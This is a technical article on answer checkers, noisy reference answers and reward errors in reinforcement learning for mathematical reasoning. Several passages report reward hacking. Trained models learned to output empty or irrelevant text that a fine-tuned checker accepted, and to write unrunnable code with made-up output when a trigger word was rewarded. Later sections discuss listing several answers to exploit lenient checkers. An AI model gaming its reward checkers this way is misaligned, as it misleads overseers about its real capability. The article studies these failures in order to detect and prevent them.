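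Tidying strings doesn't help when the equality of two answers is itself a small theorem. One Omni-MATH problem concerns a rearrangement $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of the numbers from 1 to $n$, and asks for the smallest possible sum of the terms $\min(a_i, 2i-1)$. The dataset stores the answer as an unevaluated sum, and GPT-5 gave a closed form. The two are equal:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(n+1-i,\ 2i-1) = \left\lceil \frac{n(n+1)}{3} \right\rceil$$

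The brackets on the right mean rounding up to a whole number. For $n = 4$, the terms on the left are 1, 3, 2 and 1 and add up to 7, and the 20/3 on the right rounds up to 7.

To prove it in general, note that $2i-1$ is the smaller term as long as $i \le (n+2)/3$. Let $m$ be the largest such whole number. The first $m$ terms are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, which add up to $m^2$. The remaining terms count down from $n-m$ to 1, so the whole sum is

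$$m^2 + \frac{(n-m)(n-m+1)}{2}$$

If $n = 3k$, then $m = k$ and the sum is $3k^2 + k$, which equals $n(n+1)/3$. If $n = 3k+2$, then $m = k+1$ and the sum again equals $n(n+1)/3$. If $n = 3k+1$, then $m = k+1$ and the sum is $3k^2+3k+1$, which is 1/3 more than $n(n+1)/3$, so rounding up gives the right value.

Ballon and colleagues report that Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it was structured differently from the reference answer and only one of the two rounded up. GPT-5 mini split the sum at the right place and accepted the closed form. Omni-Judge also made errors on easier cases, such as failing to recognize that a fraction and its simplified form were equal, which SymPy would have detected easily.

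A program could also test the closed form by substituting numbers, if it uses only positive whole numbers for $n$. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026), a test of symbolic mathematics, uses SymPy to simplify the difference between two expressions and also compares them at five random points. The numeric test matters because SymPy couldn't simplify two of the ten identities used to build the problems, even though both expressions equal 1.

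However, matching the reference at five points does not prove that an answer is correct. Suppose a response leaves out the rounding and gives $n(n+1)/3$. This is wrong only when $n$ leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3, so a test of five randomly chosen values of $n$ would miss the error about 13% of the time. Testing every $n$ from 1 to 20 would catch it.

In the other case, the correct answer is simple but the dataset stores it incorrectly. A problem in OlympiadBench, another test of competition problems, gives $\log_2 x - 2\log_2 y = 2$ and asks for $y$ as a function of $x$. The written solution correctly ends with $y = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$, but according to Shalyt and colleagues, the final-answer field contains "$\frac{1}{2}, \sqrt{x}$". The stray comma splits the answer into two, so a rule-based checker rejects the correct answer.

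This is a fault in the item, and a better parser wouldn't fix it. Other reference answers use commas as separators, so a checker that ignored commas would confuse the two solutions 2 and 3 with the number 23. A model-based checker given the problem might recover the intended answer, but deleting the comma would help every checker. Comparing the final-answer field with the last line of the written solution would find the error.

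### What model-based checkers gain and lose

A model-based checker can use context that rules ignore. It can accept both 45° and $\pi/4$ as answers to a question about an angle, or disregard the words "The generating function is" before a formula. Aggarwal and colleagues include that phrase among the cases where SymPy-based comparison fails. A simpler case is $-4ni$ against $-4in$, where the order of the letters and the typeface of the imaginary unit differ.

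Rules can also accept wrong answers when the answers are complicated. Of the team's 168 labelled disagreements between o3 and Math-Verify, 93 involved answers that were not equivalent. Since o3 was wrong in only about 10 of the 168 cases, Math-Verify must have accepted at least about 83 wrong answers. The team sampled both directions of disagreement equally, so these counts don't give an error rate. Still, a precision of 0.99 on ordinary competition answers may not hold for sets, matrices and piecewise functions.

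The usual way to combine the two kinds of checker is to run the rules first and use a model to check only the answers the rules reject. Huang and colleagues tested this on responses to DeepScaleR problems, using an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model and general-verifier, another small model already trained to compare answers.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 0.995 | 0.935 |
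| Untuned small model alone | 0.979 | 0.774 |
| Math-Verify, then untuned small model | 0.986 | 0.968 |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 0.994 | 0.987 |

The untuned model alone did worse than the rules, partly because it overthought easy cases, but it helped as a second check. For every 1,000 correct responses, adding it to the rules meant that 33 more correct responses were accepted, along with about 9 more wrong ones. Adding general-verifier instead meant that 52 more correct responses were accepted, along with about 1 more wrong one.

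Using the untuned model to recheck Math-Verify's rejections also improved training. A 7-billion-parameter model started with an average of 41.0 on six mathematics tests. It reached 55.0 after training on DeepScaleR with Math-Verify alone, and 57.3 with the rechecking, which added about a quarter to the training time. Gupta and Joshi list a similar gain, from 51.82 to 54.46, for the small model in *TinyV*, which also rechecks rejected answers. How much false rejections slow or limit learning depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern.

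But a more accurate checker isn't always better to train with. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to compare answers, which raised its precision and recall on the responses that Math-Verify had rejected. With this version as the second checker, the trained model's best average was only 55.6. After about 450 training steps the reward jumped, but the share of responses that GPT-4o judged correct later fell sharply. Some model-based checkers accept empty or irrelevant text, and the model in training had learned to produce it. The 55.6 comes from the best point in the run, so it understates the damage from training to the end.

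The fixed set of responses used to measure precision contained few such answers, because no model had yet been rewarded for writing them. Periodically comparing the reward with a stronger checker's verdicts, as the team did with GPT-4o, can reveal the problem during training. The team also found that a checker that outputs only a verdict was harder to fool than most checkers that write out their reasoning first. In a training run with such a checker, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts.

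Model-based checkers vary in whether they are more likely to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong responses on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Both rates were worse than those of the rule-based checker in the same comparison. Another model-based checker accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in its test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Builders therefore have to measure both rates for the model and prompt they use.

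Verdicts from a model can also be inconsistent. When Aggarwal and colleagues used one to compare eight answers in pairs, it sometimes judged A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. The same answer can also pass once and fail the next time if the checker samples its reasoning at random, as some did in the study by Huang and colleagues.

### Defects and forms that the specification excludes

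Some rejections of equivalent answers are deliberate. According to Hugging Face, Math-Verify by default rejects the inequality $1 < x < 2$ when the reference answer is the interval (1, 2), because a model asked to solve an inequality might just repeat the question. It does accept the interval when the reference answer is the inequality. For training, Hugging Face recommends switching off the repair of malformed LaTeX, so that the reward encourages valid notation.

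A checker has a defect if it fails on a form that its specification says it should handle. Rejecting a form outside the specification is expected behaviour, though it may still be a bad choice for a particular dataset. For example, the string normaliser in the audit rejected every boxed answer because it is designed to run after another program has removed the box. This is not a defect, but anyone who used the normaliser without such a program would have every boxed response rejected.

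Xin made this distinction for each checker and left the excluded forms out of the acceptance rates, but noted that these decisions are open to dispute. The string normaliser rejected all 2,696 unreduced fractions and rewritten sets, and Xin treated both forms as outside its specification. Counting them would lower its acceptance rate from 95.2% to about 87%, level with the cascade. Counting every excluded form would lower the rate for Math-Verify's plain-expression configuration from 53.8% to about 42%.

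The problem statement can also specify the form of the answer. If it asks for a fraction in lowest terms, 12/36 is incomplete, and a checker that accepts it is too lenient. If neither the problem nor the prompt mentions lowest terms, 12/36 is correct, and withholding the reward is a false rejection even if the checker's documentation excludes unreduced fractions. The model being trained has usually not seen that documentation. Adding a sentence about the required form to the prompt tells the model the rule, and is often easier than extending the checker.

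A simple test before training is to submit every reference answer to the checker as if it were a response. Xin cites an earlier result in which one checker recognised only about 94% of a dataset's own answers. If an item fails this test, the checker will probably reject correct responses to it, whether the cause is a defect or a form the checker doesn't accept. The test would probably miss the stray comma in the OlympiadBench answer, because the checker would be comparing two identical strings.

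## What training does with wrong reference answers and false rejections

Cleaning never removes every wrong reference answer, and every checker rejects some correct responses. The effect of a wrong reference answer on training depends first on whether the model ever produces that answer.

### A group of eight responses

Suppose the dataset stores 6 as the answer to the problem about Tom's marbles, but the correct answer is 7. Of the model's eight responses, five box 7 and three box 15. None matches the stored answer, so every reward and every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

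Now suppose one of the three incorrect responses gives 6 as its boxed answer instead of 15. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.3307. The response that gave 6 gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven responses get −0.38 each, including the five correct ones. The update makes 6 more likely and the correct answer, 7, less likely, so later groups may contain more 6s.

| Responses that match the wrong answer | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other response |
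|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

If seven responses box the wrong reference answer, 6, and one still boxes the correct answer, 7, the correct response gets an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight box 6, the advantages return to zero and the model keeps giving the wrong answer.

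*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot. In practice this is a matter of degree. If each response has a 5% chance of giving the wrong stored answer, a group of eight contains at least one match 34% of the time. If the chance is 56%, the share of imaginary responses to the marble problem that gave 6, nearly every group contains a match.

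The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 problems and replaced some of the labels. Inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write. Active labels were wrong answers that the program picked from the model's own responses during training, so at least one response always matched the label. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. The model averaged 24.8 before training.

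| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive labels, the model had only 80 useful problems but still improved by 11 points, whereas with 90% active labels it ended up worse than it started. The two runs at 50% nearly tied, which is odd, but they scored 57.2 and 49.1 on three tests outside mathematics.

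### When the dataset stores one of two correct answers

An incomplete reference answer has a similar effect. In the version of Tom's problem that asks how many yellow marbles he might have, the dataset stores 3 although 2 is also correct. Of eight responses, three answer 3, three answer 2 and two answer 1. The responses that answer 3 get +1.29 and all the others get −0.77, so training discourages the correct answer 2 exactly as much as the wrong answer 1.

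If this continues, the model will always answer 3. That is harmless on this problem because 3 is correct, but the update also discourages the reasoning that led to 2, which may be useful on other problems. The damage is greater when a question asks for every solution and the dataset stores only some of them, because the complete answer earns no reward.

Storing both answers removes the penalty but may not keep the model's answers varied. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO mathematically and finds that even a perfect checker drives the model towards a single correct answer, the one that was most common at the start. Both answers get the same advantage, but the more common one appears in more responses and so is reinforced more often. In the paper's equations, an answer's share of the correct responses grows if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all the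 correct answers' shares. If 60% of correct responses say 2 and 40% say 3, that sum is 0.52, so the share of 2 grows and the share of 3 shrinks. If the reference answer is incomplete and lists only 3, the model moves towards 3 instead.

### Random errors and the J formula

The simplest model of a faulty checker assumes that its errors are random. A correct response earns the reward with probability 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong response earns it with probability equal to the false acceptance rate. The difference between the two is

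$$J = 1 - (\text{false acceptance rate}) - (\text{false rejection rate})$$

Youden's index, $J$, is the share of correct responses a checker accepts minus the share of wrong responses it accepts. If a checker rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 10% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the average gap in reward between correct and wrong responses is 70% of what a perfect checker would give. For rule-based checkers that reject 5% to 22% of correct responses and accept almost no wrong ones, $J$ is between about 0.78 and 0.95.

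Rad and colleagues show that the sign of $J$ sets the direction of learning. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong responses falls towards zero. If it is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if it is negative, wrong responses take over. The size of $J$ affects only the speed, and they estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps. The result depends on several assumptions:

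- The chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on its wording or on the problem.
- Groups are large enough for averages to stand in for individual samples.
- The model already gives a correct answer some of the time.
- No penalty holds the model close to its starting point.

The estimate of twice as many steps is more accurate for the middle of training than for the end. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is $J/\sigma$. Suppose the checker rejects 30% of correct responses and accepts 20% of wrong ones, which makes $J$ 0.5. When half of the responses are correct, the gap is 1.0, compared with 2.0 for a perfect checker. When 95% are correct, the gap is 1.1, compared with 4.6, so learning is more than four times slower. A run with a fixed number of steps can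 therefore end with a lower score, even though the theory predicts that it would eventually reach the same result as with a perfect checker.

The team tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificial errors in the reward. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$. With $J = 0.3$, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

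The formula can account for this if the model is usually wrong. Suppose 10% of responses are correct. A checker that rejects 60% of correct responses and accepts 10% of wrong ones gives a gap of 0.89. If it instead rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 60% of wrong ones, the gap is only 0.62, because rewarding so many wrong responses makes the rewards vary more.

Wrong reference answers violate the first assumption, since the errors depend on the problem. On the marble problem, where the stored answer is 6, the false rejection rate is 100%. Nine of the twelve wrong responses in the original group of sixteen boxed 6, so the false acceptance rate is 75% and $J$ is −0.75. If 5% of a dataset's problems are like this and $J$ is 0.9 on the rest, the average $J$ is still high, at 0.82, but the reward favors wrong responses over correct ones on that 5%.

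But all the problems train the same model, so progress on sound problems carries over to mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, the model's most frequent answer became correct about equally often on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and that the mislabelled ones fell behind only later.

False rejections also cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight responses, although some of this may come from problem difficulty. If the stored answer has an unusual form and the checker rejects all eight correct responses, the model learns nothing from the group. If the checker accepts only one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 because of its notation.

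### Errors that depend on the response

A model can learn to trigger a checker's errors if they depend on what it writes, but not if they are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker. Without added errors, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

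Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did false rejections that depended on format. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common LaTeX marker, the models stopped using the marker and then improved as usual. Even a checker that rejected every response in English only caused a longer delay, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Models can recover like this only if the checker accepts some way of writing the correct answer. If it rejects every correct response in some area of mathematics, the models have nothing to learn from in that area.

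False acceptances had worse effects. In one test, the checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. With "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output, rather than just inserting the word into otherwise normal solutions.

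The team explains the difference by conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give responses containing the trigger. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so a perfect checker gives each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.5 if it appears in three correct responses and one wrong one, and −0.5 if it appears in one correct response and three wrong ones.

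Frequent triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while frequent triggers with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear before doing harm.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. A checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side, caused a plateau. Accepting errors on only one side led to worse results, even though it accepts fewer wrong answers. A likely reason is that the middle of the accepted range is the safest answer to aim for. If the correct answer is 100, the middle is still 100 with a range of 90 to 110, but it moves to 105 with a range of 100 to 110.

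These errors were artificial and the task was simple, but wrong reference answers in a mathematics dataset would have a comparable effect if they shared a pattern. For example, if many answer keys leave out identical pairs, a model can learn to leave them out on new problems too. Isolated copying errors have no such pattern for it to learn.

### Large gains from wrong rewards

Two studies from 2025 suggested that wrong rewards hardly matter. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with several kinds of reward. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct labels, 24.1 with incorrect labels, 21.4 with rewards assigned by coin flip, and 13.8 with a reward for any response that contained a boxed answer.

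The incorrect labels were the model's most common answers on problems where those answers were wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest many were close to the correct answers, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. Matching any label also requires a complete response with an answer the checker can extract.

The gains from coin-flip rewards need another explanation, because the expected advantage of every response is zero. Shao and colleagues show that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update, leaves a small bias, which they think favours behaviours the model already has. One of these was writing Python code in its reasoning, which was associated with higher accuracy in this model. The share of responses with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

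In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for a random 40% of questions, giving wrong answers 1 and correct answers 0. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. When they flipped 50%, which makes $J$ zero, training failed.

This tolerance looks less impressive in light of another of their experiments, in which they rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before declining, so most of the rise from 5% didn't depend on knowing which answers were correct. With correct rewards, accuracy peaked 5.6 points higher, and flipping 40% of the rewards lost 3.8 of those points, or about two-thirds. This comparison of peak scores is rough, but it measures the damage better than the 67-point gain does.

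Lv and colleagues also argue that flipping the rewards of individual responses would do less harm than flipping the rewards of every response to a question. Gupta and Joshi cite programming experiments with the opposite result. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual responses lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This makes sense under GRPO. If all eight responses to a question are correct, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal and every advantage at zero, whereas flipping a single reward gives that correct response an advantage of −2.65.

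### The labels that were not wrong

Zhu and Kang re-examined the incorrect labels from *Spurious Rewards* and found that 8 in a random sample of 20 were correct. They then compared all the labels with GPT-5 Pro's lists of correct answers, using Math-Verify and then GPT-5 as a second check, and excluded 16.4% of the labels. GPT-5 Pro found incomplete reference answers for 9.0% of the problems, so some "wrong" labels were correct answers that the reference had left out. Most of the other excluded labels were equivalent to the reference answer but written in a different form.

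The sample of 20 fits poorly with the final figure. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. The re-check may have missed some correct labels, although a manual review of 100 of GPT-5's verdicts found no errors. Any correct labels that remained would make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

After this cleaning, 12,769 problems with wrong labels remained. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on them scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than the same model trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for boxing an answer. The average drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

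The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with correct ones. The wrong labels came from the same model's earlier mistakes, so it could easily produce them again. Gupta and Joshi class these labels among the errors a model can't exploit, but the higher reward suggests it can, one problem at a time. Training on wrong labels also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. With several attempts at each problem, the share it solved was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than before training.

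Random numbers as labels were even worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This is surprising because most random labels should be inactive. Rare matches with small, easily guessed numbers may have dominated the training, since Zhu and Kang used groups of sixteen answers, in which a single accidental match gets an advantage of +3.87. The inactive strings used by Yang and colleagues were much less likely to match by accident.

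### How far the results agree

Much of the dispute comes from using different baselines. Shao and colleagues emphasise how much the model improved from its starting point, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how far it fell short of a model trained on correct labels. The results are closer together when both are compared with training on correct labels.

| Study | Reward | Model | MATH-500 score compared with correct rewards |
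|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Flipped for 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | −3.8 |
| Shao and colleagues | Labels assumed to be wrong | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −5.0 |
| Shao and colleagues | Coin flips | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −7.7 |
| Zhu and Kang | Re-checked wrong labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −9.0 |
| Shao and colleagues | Any boxed answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −15.3 |

Removing the correct labels increased the loss from 5 points to 9. The training setups differed, so the labels may not account for the whole increase. Even if they do, they explain only a small part of the original 24-point gain. Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid. That is fair for the claim that wrong labels are nearly as good as correct ones, but wrong labels can still raise this model's MATH-500 score.

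The choice of model explains much of the remaining variation in results. Shao and colleagues found that wrong and random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although $J$ was still positive, at 0.4.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems from a test published later. Much of its apparent improvement from training only raised it to the accuracy it already had when prompted without Qwen's official chat template. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards gave unstable results, and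 inverted rewards quickly made the model worse.

Memorisation probably isn't the full explanation, since Gupta and Joshi cite another study that found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. But it is a good reason to distrust MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5 models. Memorisation is less of a concern for Zhu and Kang's finding, because they also tested on AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after the model's last update.

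The type of error matters too. Lv and colleagues chose the flipped questions at random, so the flips were unrelated to the model's own mistakes, whereas the labels that Zhu and Kang tested were those mistakes.

Training settings also affect how much random errors lower scores. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a fixed training length, a penalty for moving away from the starting model and no clipping, in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. The theory predicts that training with such a penalty settles at a level that depends on $J$, so training for longer may not close the gap.

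The best evidence on natural errors comes from outside mathematics. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 62% of them. Models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected versions. Few mathematics datasets are likely to have such a high error rate. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a loss of one or two points is a reasonable guess from these results, although the small model in Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the loss can be larger.

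### Corrections during training

If the error rates are known, a simple formula can undo random errors on average. With observed reward $r$, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{r - (\text{false acceptance rate})}{J}$$

For a checker that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14, so that correct responses average 1 and wrong ones average 0. But the correction only subtracts one constant and divides by another ($J$, here 0.7), and GRPO's normalisation cancels both. The correction therefore has an effect only if it is applied after normalisation, and the corrected rewards become very noisy when $J$ is small.

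A second version, called forward correction, needs only the false rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi report that a training program can estimate this rate by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small model. The method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false rejections depended on format, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

Forward correction doesn't solve the problem of wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang tested it with half of the labels wrong and supplied the true error rates, which a dataset builder wouldn't know. They also tested four other variants of GRPO, including DAPO. No method beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests at once, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels. An average error rate doesn't show which problems have wrong answers, so the correction treats the marble problem, whose stored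 answer is 6, like any other. DAPO's filter for groups with equal rewards removes inactive wrong labels but keeps the active ones.

Methods from older research on mislabelled data don't transfer well either. Yang and colleagues tested several with half of the labels wrong and active.

| Method | Average on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 35.5 |
| Keeping the examples with the smallest loss | 18.1 |
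| Label smoothing | 35.1 |
| Confidence penalty | 36.6 |
| Online Label Refinement | 41.9 |

Keeping only examples with a small loss works for filtering out wrong labels in image classification, because mislabelled pictures tend to have a large loss. In RLVR, a small loss often means that all the responses to a problem earned the same reward, so the method keeps the problems the model learns least from.

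Online Label Refinement, the team's method, changes the labels instead of the update. After a few passes through the data, it replaces a stored answer with the model's most frequent answer if that answer has been growing more common and was also the most frequent over the earlier passes. Over 90% of the answers it selected were correct. With inactive labels, the score rose from 36.1 to 44.9. But when 90% of the labels were wrong and active, the method reached only 25.1, about where the model had started.

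The method's theory assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer more often than the wrong stored one. This assumption fails on the marble problem, where 6 is the most common response. If the share of 6s grows during the first few passes, the method could replace a correct 7 with 6. The team tested the method on artificial errors, so it is unknown how often this would happen with real ones.

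Outside information is more reliable. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step, and most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use the perfect checker at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger, but combined it with correct work. Moya and colleagues instead use their audits to adjust the update. In their language-model experiment, correctness had been falling while reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the fall. Their theory leaves out false rejections, so it offers no guarantee for a dataset with wrong reference answers.

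The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong reference answers was to check the labels again. The signals behind Online Label Refinement can help narrow down which labels to check. A builder can log every problem on which the model increasingly settles on an answer that earns no reward, and have a person or a stronger model solve those problems before anyone changes a label. This would also find correct answers that the checker rejects. It would miss a wrong reference answer that the model has already learned to give, because those responses earn full reward. The log therefore needs to start with the first pass through the data.

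## When offering several candidate answers is fair and when it exploits the checker

A response to the problem about Tom's marbles might box "7 or 15", and the checker gets the same text whether or not the problem statement includes the word "identical". If the word is missing, each number is correct under one reading, and giving both is more useful to a reader than giving either alone. If the word is included, 15 is wrong, and the response has made two guesses for one reward.

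### What a list is worth

For example, a solver might narrow a problem down to three candidate answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of matching the reference answer. The table shows the expected reward for offering one, two or all three.

| What the checker does with a list | A | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it if any answer matches | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Divides the reward by the number of answers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
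| Takes off 0.5 for each wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Rejects it if any answer is wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If any match is enough, each extra answer adds its own probability, and listing all three doubles the expected reward. Dividing the reward removes this incentive. A list of $k$ answers then earns the average of their probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k}{k} \le \max(p_1, \dots, p_k)$$

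A list can tie with the best single answer, but only if every answer on it is equally likely.

Deducting points for wrong answers discourages extra guesses if the deduction is large enough. With a deduction of $c$ for each wrong answer, adding an answer that has probability $p$ of being correct gains $p$ and loses $c(1-p)$ on average, so it raises the expected score when $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. A deduction of 0.5 puts this threshold at one third, so the solver offers only A. A deduction of 0.25 lowers it to 0.2, and adding B becomes worthwhile.

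Under GRPO, this incentive changes how the model answers. For example, a model might give eight responses to one problem, under a checker that accepts any match. Six commit to a single answer, and three of those are right. The other two list every candidate, so they are rewarded too. The five rewarded responses each get an advantage of +0.77, and the three unrewarded ones each get −1.29. The six that commit average −0.26, compared with +0.77 for the two that list, so the update favours listing.

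*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a similar argument, as a conjecture, about why models reach answers by trial and error. When only the final answer counts, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model derived it or found it by search.

The sums in the table are also the same whatever the reason for the solver's doubt. The wording may allow three readings, and the solver may have worked out all three correctly. In that case, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the chances that the author meant each one. Or the wording may be clear and the solver may have lost track of the calculation. A rule that only counts matches can't reward the careful solver for a list without also rewarding the confused one. Dividing the reward by the number of answers stops the confused solver from gaining by listing several, but it also gives the careful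 solver only a third of the reward for three correct answers.

### Five questions to ask about a list

Of the two solvers, only the one unsure about a calculation can settle the doubt by working more carefully, because more careful work can't show which of two meanings an author had in mind. The following questions are based on this difference, and answering them requires the problem statement, the whole response, and sometimes other responses from the same model.

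- Does the problem support each reading? *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of whether models ask about unclear questions, counts a question as unambiguous if it has no second *reasonable* interpretation. The qualification matters, because almost any sentence has a far-fetched second meaning and a solver who wants to hedge can find it.
- Does the response tie each answer to a stated reading, and is the answer correct under that reading? "12 if order counts, 6 if it doesn't" makes two claims, which can both be true. "12 or 6" leaves the reader to work out when each number applies. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) includes a rubric for spotting contradictions in models' answers that draws the line in the same place. Two incompatible answers left unresolved are a contradiction, but one result under each of two assumptions is not.
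- Does the response commit where only one answer is possible? Ambiguity about order doesn't excuse an answer of "12 or 13" for ordered pairs.
- Did the task demand one answer? If so, the response should choose the likelier reading, box the answer to that, and mention the other reading in the text outside the box.
- Would the response be the same under another checker? A solver who gives two answers because a word has two meanings would do the same for a human reader. A solver who gives them because any match earns the reward would stop if the checker began dividing the reward.

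A single response rarely shows whether a model offered several answers because the problem was ambiguous, but many responses together can. Suppose reviewers have sorted a sample of problems into ambiguous and sound ones. A model that offers several answers on 40% of the ambiguous problems and 1% of the sound ones is probably reacting to the wording. If the rate is 20% on both, the wording has little effect. A builder can track the rate on sound problems from the start of training, and a steady rise is a good reason to look at what the checker accepts.

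### Five cases

**Both roots of a quadratic.** If a problem asks for the solutions of $x^2 - 15x + 50 = 0$, the response "x = 5 or x = 10" is one complete answer with two parts. An answer with different cases for a variable in the problem is also one complete answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which describes a set of olympiad-level tests, gives an example whose original answer is 0 if $m$ is odd and 1 if $m$ is even.

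Giving both roots of the quadratic is wrong if the context rules one out. If $x$ is the number of children in a group of fewer than eight, only 5 is possible, and a response that still gives both roots hasn't finished the problem. Software can easily lose the difference between a complete set of solutions and a list of guesses. An extraction prompt in *MMFineReason* (2026), written to prepare training data, turns "x = 5 or x = 10" into "5, 10". If a checker applied the same rule to responses, it would probably also turn "5 or 10, I'm not sure which" into "5, 10".

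If a problem asks how many pairs $(m, n)$ of positive integers up to 100 have $mn-1$ dividing $m^2+n^2$, the answer "12 ordered pairs, or 6 if order doesn't matter" is fair, because the wording supports both readings and each count is correct. If the instructions ask for one boxed number, it is reasonable to box 12 and mention 6 in the explanation, since $(m, n)$ usually means an ordered pair.

Suppose the marble problem says "identical", and a solver answers "6 or 7" because they aren't sure whether to count the yellow pair. These are two guesses, since the problem tests exactly whether that pair counts. Writing "6 if the yellow pair doesn't count, 7 if it does" doesn't turn them into two valid readings, because nothing in the statement excludes the yellow pair. The solver could fairly write "7, though I'm not certain about the yellow pair", which admits the doubt and still answers the question.

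Answering "3/8, or 0.375" is fair because both forms are the same number, so the second gives no extra chance of having the right value. A checker that compares strings may still reject a box with both forms in it. "1/3, or about 0.333" is also fair because "about" marks the decimal as an approximation. "0.37 or 0.375" is a hedge because those are two different numbers, and the solver ought to know which one is exact.

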